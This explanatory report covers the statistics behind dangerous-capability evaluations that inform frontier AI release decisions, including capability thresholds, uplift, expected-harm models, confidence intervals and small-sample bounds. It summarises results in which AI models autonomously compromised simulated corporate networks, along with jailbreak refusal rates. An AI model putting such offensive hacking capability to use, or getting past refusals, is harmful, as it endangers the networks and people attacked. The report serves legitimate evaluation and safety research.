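# Uncertainty in AI capability evaluations that inform release decisions

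## How does a capability evaluation lead to a release decision?

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause severe harm, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into a hospital's computer network. Developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their day, run these evaluations before release. They compare the results with a capability threshold, the level they have set in advance at which they must add safeguards or withhold the model. To make the release decision, a developer must infer from the model's performance in a test environment what will happen once many people, a few of them malicious, can use it. This inference takes several steps, and the developer can be wrong at any of them.

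Developers have based release decisions on capability evaluations for only a few years. OpenAI first published its policy for these decisions, the Preparedness Framework, in December 2023, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). By April 2025, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft had similar policies, according to *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), an overview from the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body. The evaluations mostly cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, and AI systems that could carry out AI research by themselves.

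### Forms of evaluation

Question sets are the least expensive evaluations, and developers can run them quickly on every new version of a model. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, for example, tests knowledge of biology, chemistry and computer security that a malicious person might want, and is scored by the percentage of correct answers. But a model that knows the theory of a procedure may still be unable to carry it out or guide someone else through it, and the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that such automated tests often give an incomplete picture.

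In an agent task, the model receives tools and a goal and works towards the goal without help. Much of the testing for hacking ability uses agent tasks. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a cyber range as a simulated computer network that experts build for a model to attack from beginning to end.

In a human uplift study, researchers give only some participants access to the model, then compare how far those with and without it get on a task that stands in for part of an attack. These studies are slow and expensive, but they come closest to measuring what the developer wants to know, because the concern in most of these domains is what a person could do with a model's help.

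Developers rarely run every evaluation on every model. The Frontier Model Forum describes a rough order. If a new model scores consistently below an older one that the developer has already judged safe, that comparison may be enough. Otherwise, the developer tests for skills that experts consider bottlenecks, such as the ability to talk a novice through laboratory work. If no bottleneck clearly remains, the developer simulates a large part of the attack. The first step saves work, but any mistake in judging the older model carries over to the new one.

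### Uplift, marginal risk and two kinds of threshold

Uplift is the increase in what a person can achieve with the model over what the same person achieves with other available tools. Its size depends heavily on what counts as available. Suppose 10% of novices complete a task with textbooks and a search engine, 25% with an AI model already on the market, and 30% with the new model. The new model's uplift is 20 percentage points when compared with textbooks and a search engine, but only 5 when compared with the existing model.

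Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses both comparisons. For its misuse thresholds, Google measures added harm against a world without generative AI. When it decides whether the remaining risk of a release is acceptable, it also considers which capabilities other public models already offer and how well their developers have protected them. This second comparison concerns marginal risk, the risk that one release adds to the world as it already is. A model can therefore cross the threshold and still pose little marginal risk. Relying on marginal risk alone is dangerous because a series of releases could each add 5 points and look minor beside the last, yet together help novices a great deal.

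Companies also base their thresholds on different things. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) bases its two cyber thresholds, High and Critical, on what the model can do. A model is High if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". It is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" given only a general goal. Google bases its threshold on added harm. A model reaches it by providing "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks for additional expected harm at severe scale".

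These wordings are current, although OpenAI's may change. Version 3.1 of Google's framework, from April 2026, keeps the cyber wording of September 2025. OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). But OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published in November, still uses the old levels. It rates the company's newest models Critical for cybersecurity, in a passage that thezvi reproduces in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

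*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) points out that, because the thresholds differ in kind, the same model could meet OpenAI's High level without reaching Google's threshold. It may be able to do something dangerous that would add little harm. Conversely, ailabwatch objected in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that High depends on "automating" attacks, when AI might give human attackers an enormous boost well before it automates anything. The text is vague enough to justify the objection, but OpenAI may not have intended so narrow a reading. It lists automation as one way of removing bottlenecks, and in a post on cyber resilience it counts models that "meaningfully assist" complex intrusions as High. A capability threshold is easier to test than an added-harm threshold, which is closer to what people care about but requires a developer to work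 through the whole chain of inferences.

### The chain, link by link

On December 1, 2026, AISI published results from Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range, a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. The models started on a machine with network access but no login credentials, and had to gain administrative control of the research division's Windows systems. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its completed runs, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded, as Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. Both Astra models had already been released, but a developer who got the same result before a release would face the same steps.

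The score of 12 successes in 12 runs comes from attacks on a single network, but the capability of interest is whether the model can break into well-defended networks in general. The network was small and had no cloud services or real users, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). AISI had also switched off one Windows protection for technical reasons, and a router fault let the models pose as machines inside the network. All of this may make the score overstate the models' capability. But Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI regards the results as a minimum, and that better supporting software, a bigger computing budget or a human guide might have improved them. Testers' efforts to bring out a model's full capability are called elicitation, and weak elicitation gives low scores.

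A score can also mislead because of contamination, meaning that the model saw the answers in training. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Worried about contamination, OpenAI built a new version from 20 flaws disclosed more recently. Scores also depend on the choice of tasks. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports that the model solved 63 percent of Irregular's Easy challenges, 30 percent of the Medium, 39 percent of the Hard and none of the Elite. Any average over those groups depends on how many challenges of each kind the tester included. The model also did better on Hard than on Medium, which may be chance, or may mean that people are poor at judging which tasks are difficult for a model.

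**From capability to uplift.** AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker. A skilled criminal group that can already break into such networks might gain mainly speed and lower costs (GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168). A novice might become able to carry out an entire attack, or might never get far enough into a real network to use the model's skill. The test range also had no human defenders, and AISI tested the models with their safeguards disabled. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation (Infosecurity Magazine, *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*). The usual mistake in moving from capability to uplift is to treat what the model did alone as a measure of what a person would do with it, which can overstate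 or understate the uplift.

**From uplift to expected harm.** Expected harm is the average harm over all the ways that events might turn out, weighted by their probability. Anterola and colleagues calculate it for each type of attack as

expected harm per year = *N* × *P* × *h*

where *N* is the number of attempts per year, *P* the probability that an attempt succeeds, and *h* the average harm from a success. With invented figures, 1,000 attempts at a 10 percent success rate and $1 million each come to $100 million. If a model raises the attempts to 1,500 and the success rate to 12 percent, the total becomes 1,500 × 0.12 × $1 million = $180 million, and the added harm is $80 million.

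Zero Energy helps estimate *P*, but only for attacks that meet no human resistance. It does not show how many criminals would use the model, whom they would attack, or how quickly defenders would use similar models to repair their systems. Even the current damage from cybercrime is uncertain. Anterola and colleagues adopt a worldwide estimate of $500 billion a year, with a 90 percent interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. A model that raised the total by exactly 1 percent would therefore add $5 billion a year under the central estimate, and between $1 billion and $10 billion across the interval. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 were $16.6 billion, about a thirtieth of the central estimate. Anterola and colleagues treat that figure as a lower bound because it includes only reported losses, and they describe their own inputs on attack volumes and success rates as illustrative.

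**From expected harm to release.** A company can still release a model that crosses a capability threshold. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the release of GPT-6 Astra, the company's first model at the Critical level, with stronger safeguards. The decision then also depends on measurements of the safeguards. In OpenAI's tests with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals, Astra refused 91.5 percent of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The refusal rate does not show how much real misuse the remaining 8.5 percent would allow, since attackers can keep trying until they find a prompt that works. Anterola and colleagues judge the evidence in their own model to be weakest on how release conditions affect harm. Someone must then decide how much remaining risk is tolerable. Google asks whether safeguards have brought it to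 "an acceptable level", and acknowledges that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis".

### Kinds of error and their costs

More testing reduces only some of the uncertainty between an evaluation and a release decision. It reduces sampling error, which comes from running a limited number of tasks, trials or participants. If AISI had run GPT-6.2 Astra another 12 times, for example, one of the runs might have failed. More testing does not reduce systematic error, which pushes results in one direction. With the router fault in place, a thousand further runs would all have begun with the same advantage. Evaluators need to find and correct the fault behind a systematic error, or at least estimate the size of its effect.

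Uncertainty about the model of harm is harder to handle. This model is the set of assumptions used to estimate damage from uplift, such as the equation above. Anterola and colleagues assume in their main calculation that AI changes the number of attacks and their success rate but not the harm per successful attack. If AI let attackers hit larger targets, the calculation would miss the extra damage, however carefully AISI had tested *P*. Two teams that agreed on every test result could still produce harm estimates that differ by a large factor.

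These errors matter because they can put a model on the wrong side of a threshold. A false negative is a judgement that a model is below the threshold when it is above it. The developer then releases a dangerous model without the safeguards that its policy requires. The severity of this error depends partly on whether the developer can withdraw the model. ailabwatch considers misuse less worrying for models that stay on the developer's servers, because small-scale misuse would probably be discovered first and the developer could then withdraw the model. A developer cannot withdraw a model after publishing its weights, the numbers that make it up, because anyone may have copied them.

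A false positive is the opposite mistake, a judgement that a model is above the threshold when it is below. It causes delay, costs money and stops people from doing useful work. In cybersecurity, that work includes defence. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged its limits on Astra would stop some agencies and businesses from fixing weaknesses in their own systems. OpenAI set those limits because it believes Astra had crossed the threshold. After a false positive, the same limits would hinder defenders without protecting them.

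A developer that acts when it cannot rule out a capability level, before confirming that the model has reached it, lowers the chance of a false negative but accepts more false positives. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, and it paused internal work that did not meet stricter security controls. It did not conclude that the model had reached that level until September 1.

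To make that trade sensibly, the developer needs to know how uncertain the whole judgement is, but the confidence interval usually reported with a test result covers only the first part of it. For 12 successes in 12 runs, a standard 95 percent confidence interval (a range from a method that captures the true value in 95 percent of repeated studies) puts the success rate on that network between about 74 and 100 percent, so the top is about 1.4 times the bottom. Even if real attacks succeeded at the same rate, the number of attempts per year might be known only to within a factor of ten. The highest estimate of expected harm would then be about 14 times the lowest, and the uncertainty in the score would account for only a factor of 1.4. The Zero Energy results give no interval for the step from the model's solo performance to its value for a human attacker, because AISI did not test that step.

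## How precise is an evaluation score?

The interval of 74 to 100 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra covers only one simulated network. The precision of a score on a set of tasks also depends on what the score is meant to estimate. A score of 60 percent on 40 hacking tasks can estimate how well the model does on those 40 tasks, or how well it would do on all the similar tasks the testers might have written. The second is much harder to estimate precisely, but a release decision nearly always depends on it, because attackers will not be working on the test tasks.

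### Fixed tasks and the tasks they stand for

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026; US National Institute of Standards and Technology report NIST AI 800-3) distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the fixed set of questions in a test. Generalized accuracy is performance on all potential questions similar to those in the test.

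The average score is the best estimate of both benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy, but the uncertainty differs. For benchmark accuracy, sampling error arises only because the model may answer the same question differently on another try. For generalized accuracy, it also arises from the choice of questions in the test. Keller and colleagues tested 22 frontier models on three benchmarks, including GPQA-Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. Some pairs of models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, according to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work. This matters to a developer that wants to skip further tests because a new model scored below an older, safe one. The new model may be worse on those questions without being worse at the skill they test.

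The wider population of tasks is partly imaginary. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions in a test as random draws from an infinite, unseen collection. Dangerous-capability tasks aren't chosen at random, though. Experts write the ones they can think of and have the resources to build, so the interval covers, at best, other tasks the same people might have produced in the same way. For example, all 41 tasks in ExploitBench involve flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, according to UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). (CAISI is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, NIST's AI testing centre.) Adding a thousand more V8 flaws would make the score very precise, but testers would still have to guess how the model would perform against other targets, such as a hospital's database.

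### Standard errors and repeated runs

The standard error is the usual measure of sampling error. It is the typical distance between the measured average and the true one. When each trial ends in success or failure, Miller's starting point is

standard error = √(*s*(1 − *s*) / *n*)

where *s* is the average score and *n* the number of independent trials. A 95 percent confidence interval then runs from 1.96 standard errors below the score to 1.96 above it. For a score of 50 percent on 400 trials, the standard error is √(0.25 / 400) = 0.025, or 2.5 percentage points, and the interval runs from about 45 to 55 percent.

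The formula works only if the trials are independent, and in agent evaluations they often are not. Suppose the 400 trials are 40 tasks run 10 times each. A model that solves a task once will probably solve it again, so a second run adds less information than a run on a new task would. The effective number of independent trials falls from 400 if runs of the same task are uncorrelated to 40 if they are perfectly correlated.

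Survey statisticians summarise the loss as a design effect, the factor by which the correlation inflates the variance (the square of the standard error):

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*

where *m* is the number of runs per task and *ρ* the correlation. With 10 runs and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5. The 400 trials are then worth 400 / 5.5, or about 73 independent ones, and the standard error is √(0.25 / 73), or about 5.9 points. The interval widens to between 38 and 62 percent.

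Miller's formula for clustered data gives the same answer without requiring anyone to know the correlation in advance:

clustered standard error = √(SE² + (1 / *n*²) × Σ(*sᵢ* − *s*)(*sⱼ* − *s*))

Here SE is the simple standard error, and the sum runs over every ordered pair of different trials on the same task. If two trials of a task tend to land on the same side of the average, the products of their deviations are mostly positive and the standard error grows. In the example, each pair contributes 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125 on average. There are 40 × 10 × 9 = 3,600 pairs, so the sum is 450, and dividing by 400² gives 0.0028. Adding the simple variance of 0.0006 gives 0.0034, whose square root is again about 5.9 points.

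The same 400 trials give a much smaller standard error if the score only has to describe the 40 fixed tasks. A correlation of 0.5 means that half of the variance comes from differences between tasks and half from the model's inconsistency when it repeats the same task. Only the inconsistency adds error to the benchmark accuracy, so the standard error is √(0.125 / 400), or about 1.8 points. The simple figure of 2.5 points is too large for the fixed tasks and less than half of what it should be for the wider population.

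Running the same tasks more often barely reduces the uncertainty about the score on the wider population of tasks. With 100 runs per task (4,000 trials), the standard error would fall only from 5.9 to 5.6 points, and no number of further runs would bring it much lower. Spreading the original 400 trials over 80 tasks, with five runs each, would cut it to 4.3, and spreading them over 400 tasks, with one run each, would cut it to 2.5. Testers with money left over should usually spend it on new tasks.

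The correlation of 0.5 is an assumption, and evaluators have to measure the real one. In one of Miller's examples, the model's chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent across the questions, which gives a correlation of one third. The design effect would then be 4 and the standard error 5 points. Miller also measured the effect on real tests with Anthropic's models. On DROP, a reading test that asks many questions about each passage, clustering raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34, so the 9,622 questions gave about as much precision as 1,000 independent ones. On RACE-H, another reading test, clustering raised the standard error by 10 percent.

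Dangerous-capability evaluations have few tasks. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, models got five attempts at each of 70 hacking tasks, only eight of them at expert level. If the correlation between attempts at the same task were 0.5, the 40 expert attempts would provide about as much information as 13 independent ones, and a score of 50 percent would have a standard error of nearly 14 percentage points. The expert tasks also matter most for a threshold such as OpenAI's Critical level.

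Comparisons between models can be more precise than the separate scores if both models are tested on the same tasks. If both find the same tasks hard, an unlucky choice of tasks lowers both scores and mostly cancels in the difference. Suppose two models each have a standard error of 5.9 points. If an analyst treats the scores as unrelated, the standard error of the difference is 8.3 points. With a correlation of 0.5 between the models' results, Miller's paired formula gives 5.9. The smallest statistically significant gap falls from about 16 points to about 11.5.

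Some testers try to remove the randomness from a model's answers by lowering its temperature, the setting that controls how much they vary. Miller advises against this. With the randomness removed, a model that would get a true-or-false question right 60 percent of the time always gets it right, and one that would get it right 40 percent of the time always gets it wrong. In Miller's example, this triples the variance between questions, which further runs cannot reduce. The testers would also be measuring a model that behaves differently from the one released.

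### Small tests

Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 relies on the central limit theorem, which states that the average of many independent results approximately follows a bell-shaped normal curve. Ten results are too few for this approximation to be reliable. If a model succeeds in 2 runs out of 10, the standard error is 12.6 points and the interval runs from −5 to 45 percent, although a success rate cannot be negative. If it succeeds in all 10, the standard error is zero, which wrongly implies that the testers know the rate exactly.

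In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated tests of 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions with known true success rates. They then measured each kind of interval's coverage, which is how often it contained the true rate. With 100 questions, the usual 95 percent interval had a coverage of only 92.5 percent. The bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly drawing new samples from the results, also had too little coverage.

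Most of the shortfall comes from tests where the model gets every question right or every question wrong, which happens more often when there are fewer questions. These results produce an interval of zero width that misses the true rate. Bowyer and colleagues spread the true success rates evenly between 0 and 100 percent, which makes every number of correct answers equally likely. With 100 questions, these are 2 of 101 possible results, so they reduce coverage by about 2 percentage points. With 10 questions, they are 2 of 11, so the supposed 95 percent interval contains the true rate at most 82 percent of the time. Specialised tests are often small because they are expensive to build. CUAD, a set of 510 labelled legal contracts, cost an estimated $2 million.

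Exact binomial intervals do not rely on the normal curve. The standard version, the Clopper-Pearson interval, contains the true success rates that are compatible with the result. For 2 successes in 10 runs, the lower limit is the rate at which a model would succeed twice or more only 2.5 percent of the time, which is about 3 percent. The upper limit is the rate at which it would succeed twice or fewer only 2.5 percent of the time, about 56 percent. The method guarantees at least 95 percent coverage whatever the true rate is, but coverage is higher for most rates, so the interval is wider than necessary. The Wilson interval uses the normal curve but calculates the spread separately for each candidate rate. For the same result, it runs from about 6 to 51 percent.

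A Bayesian analysis starts from a prior, a distribution that describes which success rates seemed plausible before the test, and updates it with the results. If every rate is equally plausible at first, the updated distribution is

Beta(1 + successes, 1 + failures)

a standard curve over the numbers from 0 to 1. For 2 successes in 10 it is Beta(3, 9), and the middle 95 percent of it runs from about 6 to 52 percent. This is a credible interval. Given the prior and the data, there is a 95 percent probability that the true rate lies inside it, which is what many people wrongly take a confidence interval to mean.

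With so few runs, the prior matters. A tester who expected a success rate of about 10 percent might start from Beta(1, 9). The same 2 successes would then give an interval from about 3 to 33 percent, which is entirely below a 40 percent threshold, while the interval under the even prior was not. Bowyer and colleagues use the even prior so that the interval depends on the test results rather than the tester's expectations.

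They recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals over exact ones because exact intervals are too wide. That is good advice for comparing chatbots, but the case for the exact interval is stronger in a threshold decision, because the upper limit matters most and the exact interval's guarantee holds at every true rate, not just on average. In this case, the exact interval's upper limit is 56 percent instead of 51 or 52.

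### Ten runs on "The Last Ones"

AISI's cyber range The Last Ones simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, across four subnetworks and about 20 machines. The model starts inside the network without login credentials and has to reach a protected database. AISI estimates this would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI usually gives each model 10 runs.

In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range. The Decoder reported that it did so in 3 of 10 runs and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in 2 of 10. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported 3 of 10 for GPT-5.5 and 6 of 10 for a newer version of Mythos Preview. In July, the joint assessment by UK AISI and CAISI added Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and reported best results of 6 and 7 of 10.

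| Model | Runs completed | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 | 0.3% to 45% |
| GPT-5.5, as first reported | 2 of 10 | 3% to 56% |
| Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| Best result by July 2026 | 7 of 10 | 35% to 93% |

The intervals are so wide that most of them overlap heavily. Mythos Preview's success rate appears to have doubled between the two versions, but if both had the same true rate and 9 of the 20 runs succeeded, a gap of three or more successes would still arise by chance about 37 percent of the time. A Bayesian comparison with even priors gives a probability of about 90 percent that the newer version is better. That probability covers any improvement, however small, so it does not conflict with the 37 percent figure, and neither figure would support a claim that the rate doubled.

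Counting only completed runs discards information because a run that stops at step 30 counts the same as one that stops at step 3. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the most capable US models averaged 28.5. These averages are better evidence of a gap than the completion counts of 1 and 6, whose difference falls just short of the usual threshold for significance on an exact test. The sample is still only 10 independent runs, not 320 trials, because the steps come in sequence and a model that gets stuck at step 11 also misses the remaining 21.

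AISI's graphs of average progress on the range also have shaded bands, which extend from the worst run to the best. These bands are easy to mistake for confidence intervals, but they can only widen as testers add runs, whereas a confidence interval generally narrows.

Decisions about which runs to count can noticeably change an interval. Mathur reports that an infrastructure problem cut short one of GPT-6 Astra's 12 runs on Zero Energy, the harder range. With 11 successes in 11 completed runs, the exact interval starts at 72 percent. If AISI had counted the interrupted run as a failure, the interval would start at 62 percent. Excluding the run is reasonable because the fault was unrelated to the model, but evaluators need to set rules for excluding runs before they see the results.

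In the terms of the clustering formula, 10 runs on The Last Ones are a single cluster, and a single cluster gives no estimate of how much the success rate varies between networks. AISI had two ranges in May 2026, and the newer Mythos Preview finished the second, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 runs. Two networks are still too few to support a useful interval for networks in general. AISI accordingly treats comparisons based on its ranges as weaker evidence than those from its larger set of short tasks. It has since built several harder ranges, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). More ranges of similar difficulty would do more for this estimate than more runs on any one of them. (Models that never finish a range raise a separate problem, which the next section takes up.)

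### Pooling results across tasks

When each task has only a few runs, hierarchical models offer a compromise between estimating every task separately, which gives very wide intervals, and pooling all the runs, which ignores the differences between tasks. They estimate each task's success rate together with the spread of success rates across tasks, so the results on one task inform the estimates for the others.

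The model that Bowyer and colleagues use for clustered data shows how this works. It has an overall success rate, *θ*, and a number *d* that describes how alike the tasks are. Each task's own rate is a random draw from Beta(*dθ*, *d*(1 − *θ*)). If *θ* and *d* are known, the estimate for a single task is

(*dθ* + successes) / (*d* + runs)

Suppose the overall rate is 50 percent and the model solves a new task in 3 runs out of 3. The estimate from those runs alone is 100 percent. If tasks differ greatly (*d* = 1, the correlation of 0.5 used earlier), the estimate is (0.5 + 3) / (1 + 3), or 88 percent. If tasks are similar (*d* = 9, a correlation of 0.1), it is (4.5 + 3) / (9 + 3), or 63 percent. In practice the analyst does not know *θ* or *d* and estimates both from the data, with a prior on each, so the final interval includes the uncertainty about both.

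HiBayES, a framework for analysing AI evaluations, applies the same idea to more levels, such as runs within tasks and tasks within subject areas. It uses generalized linear models. For pass-or-fail results, these typically add up the effects of the AI model, the task and the subject area on the log-odds of success (the logarithm of the ratio between the chance of success and the chance of failure). Analysts can try several versions, for example with and without a difference between subject areas, and compare how well each fits the data.

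The framework is meant to work even with fewer than 20 data points per evaluation. A task with 3 successes in 5 runs has an exact interval from 15 to 95 percent, which is nearly useless. If a dozen related tasks have success rates close to 60 percent, a hierarchical model can make that interval much narrower. The extra precision comes from assuming that the tasks are similar, meaning that the analyst had no reason, before seeing the results, to expect any particular task to differ from the others. With only two or three tasks, the data give little information about how much success rates vary between tasks, so the result depends largely on the prior.

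Pooling results across tasks can hide a dangerous capability. A model might be mediocre at most laboratory tasks but excellent at the one step that stops most novices. Pooling would pull the estimate for that step towards the average and make the model look safer than it is. Analysts can reduce this risk by modelling known bottlenecks as a separate group, or by reporting the unpooled result next to the pooled one.

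The evidence that hierarchical models give reliable intervals is good but somewhat circular. In Bowyer and colleagues' simulations with clustered questions, only the Bayesian method that modelled the clusters had the right coverage at every sample size. Miller's clustered standard errors failed on small samples. But the simulated data came from the same kind of model that the Bayesian method assumes, which gave it an advantage it would not have with real tasks. When Bowyer and colleagues drew the data from different priors, the Bayesian method's coverage generally stayed at least as good as that of the usual intervals. They did not show what happens when tasks fall into groups that the model leaves out.

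Keller and colleagues applied a generalized linear mixed model, which estimates an underlying ability for each AI model and a difficulty for each question, to real benchmarks. On GPQA-Diamond, it gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than simpler methods did, with similar central estimates. Unlike simple averages, it also provides some ways to check its assumptions. The estimated difficulties were only weakly related to the difficulty labels that the question writers had assigned. Testers who use human judgement to sort tasks into "novice" and "expert" may therefore be averaging over tasks of very different difficulty.

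The same analysis shows where extra runs would help. The tested models averaged about 83 percent on both "Penguins in a Table" and "Formal Fallacies", two sets of reasoning problems. On the penguin problems, they were fairly consistent on each question but varied more from one question to the next, so adding new questions would be more useful. The logic problems in "Formal Fallacies" showed the opposite pattern, so repeating questions would be more useful there.

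Pilditch's *Knowing When to Stop* presents optstop, a method that uses hierarchical estimates while a test is running to keep sampling where uncertainty is high and stop where the estimate is already precise. Across nine validation settings of a test with 200 questions and 10 runs each, it cut between 57 and 97 percent of the planned trials without changing the overall conclusions. The method is more cautious with weak models, for which rare successes matter most. This caution is essential in dangerous-capability evaluations, where a single success may be alarming.

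Statistical models of this kind can also combine several tests into one scale. UK AISI and CAISI place AI models on a scale of cyber capability where each 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. A model that solves half of the tasks has odds of 1 to 1, so a model 400 points higher would have odds of 10 to 1 and solve about 91 percent. Kimi K3 has a wider interval than the other models because its position comes only from ExploitBench, which tests V8 flaws. If Kimi K3 is unusually good or bad at V8 flaws compared with the rest of hacking, its position will be systematically too high or too low. The interval covers that error only if the analyst builds such differences into the statistical model.

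### Time horizons

METR (2026), a research non-profit, measures capability by the length of tasks a model can complete, where length is the time a skilled person needs. METR gives the model software tasks of many lengths and fits an S-shaped curve to show how its success rate falls as tasks get longer. The model's 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 percent.

For Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, METR's first estimate was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95 percent interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The upper limit is about 11 times the lower one and much further from the central estimate. METR did not believe that the model could handle 20-hour tasks, and attributed the high upper limit to a shortage of long tasks. To find the task length at which a model's success rate drops below half, testers need tasks that the model often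 fails, and they run out of such tasks as models improve.

AISI had the same problem with its own time horizons for hacking tasks, which estimate the task length at which a model succeeds 80 percent of the time. AISI explains that only six tasks in its set take a human expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview solved all six every time. GPT-5.5 solved five every time, and it solved the sixth on every attempt once AISI lifted a limit on its computing budget. With so few failures, AISI cannot tell from the data whether success would start to fall at 15 hours or at 50.

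To calculate the intervals, AISI draws 1,000 new samples from its own results, choosing tasks at random with replacement and then choosing runs within those tasks, and recalculates the horizon each time. Each task is missing from about 37 percent of the samples. When the one long task that gave GPT-5.5 trouble is missing, the model has a perfect record on the longest tasks and the estimated horizon can rise sharply, so the upper part of the interval depends heavily on that task. The lengths of the six longest tasks are also uncertain, because AISI has timed only a few people on them.

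The choice of tasks can substantially change the same model's horizon. When METR introduced a new task set in January 2026, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 percent, and its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 percent. The estimate for Opus 4.5 rose by 11 percent, to about 5 hours 20 minutes. The estimated doubling time for horizons since 2024 also fell, from 109 days on the old tasks to 89 days on the new ones. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty.

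METR's intervals are meant to cover the results that an entirely new set of tasks would give, so, like generalized accuracy, they are estimates for a wider population of tasks. The January update was a milder test of these intervals because the old and new task sets overlap substantially. The 55 percent shift for GPT-5 came from replacing or adding only some of the tasks.

If a developer set a threshold at 16 hours, the original result for Opus 4.5 would not rule out that the model had reached it. The central estimate was about 5 hours, but the original interval included 16. METR had other reasons to doubt such a long horizon, including its staff's experience with the model and the model's performance on other benchmarks. Those reasons may well be good, but they are expert judgement, and the interval does not account for them. To rule out 16 hours by measurement, the testers would need more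 tasks of about that length and longer, and the model would have to fail enough of them.

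## What does it prove when a model never succeeds?

Before April 2026, no model had finished AISI's cyber range The Last Ones. Developers hope to see this kind of null result, in which the dangerous behaviour never appears, before a release. But if the test is short, a model that can occasionally do the task will often produce the same result as a model that cannot do it at all.

### The upper bound after zero successes

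If a model succeeds with probability *p* on each independent trial, it fails *n* times in a row with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The exact 95 percent upper bound is the value of *p* at which that probability is only 5 percent. Solving (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 gives

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

After 10 failures the bound is 1 − 0.05^0.1, or about 26 percent, and after 15 it is about 18 percent. These bounds are one-sided because only the upper limit is in question. The intervals given earlier for The Last Ones are two-sided, so they reserve half of the permitted error for the lower limit and would extend to 31 percent after 10 failures.

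The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so for more than about 30 trials the bound is close to 3/*n*. Medical statisticians call this the rule of three. In *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design*, Colombi, Beraha and colleagues (2026) trace the warning behind the rule, that seeing no adverse events in a trial does not make the risk zero, to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

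Anterola and colleagues list success rates on The Last Ones of "< 0.05" for Claude Opus 4.5, which failed all 15 runs, and for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, which each failed all 10. Those runs are too few to show that the rates are below 5 percent. A model with a true success rate of 5 percent would fail 10 runs in a row 60 percent of the time, and 15 in a row 46 percent of the time. Even if every rate is treated as equally plausible beforehand, 10 failures leave only a 43 percent probability that the true rate is below 5 percent. Ruling out a rate of 5 percent or higher with 95 percent confidence takes 59 failures in a row (0.95^59 is 0.048, while 0.95^58 is 0.051). GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy cost $168. At that price, 59 runs would cost about $9,900, which is little for a large developer.

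The same list puts GPT-4o at about 0.00, although it too failed all 10 runs. GPT-4o completed 1.7 of the 32 steps on average, with a smaller computing budget, while Opus 4.6 completed 16, so the entries seem to reflect more than the number of completed runs. Partial progress reasonably suggests that GPT-4o was further from finishing, but it doesn't justify the specific figure of 0.05. Some tests on the range use even fewer runs. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) uses five per model, and five failures can't rule out success rates up to 45 percent.

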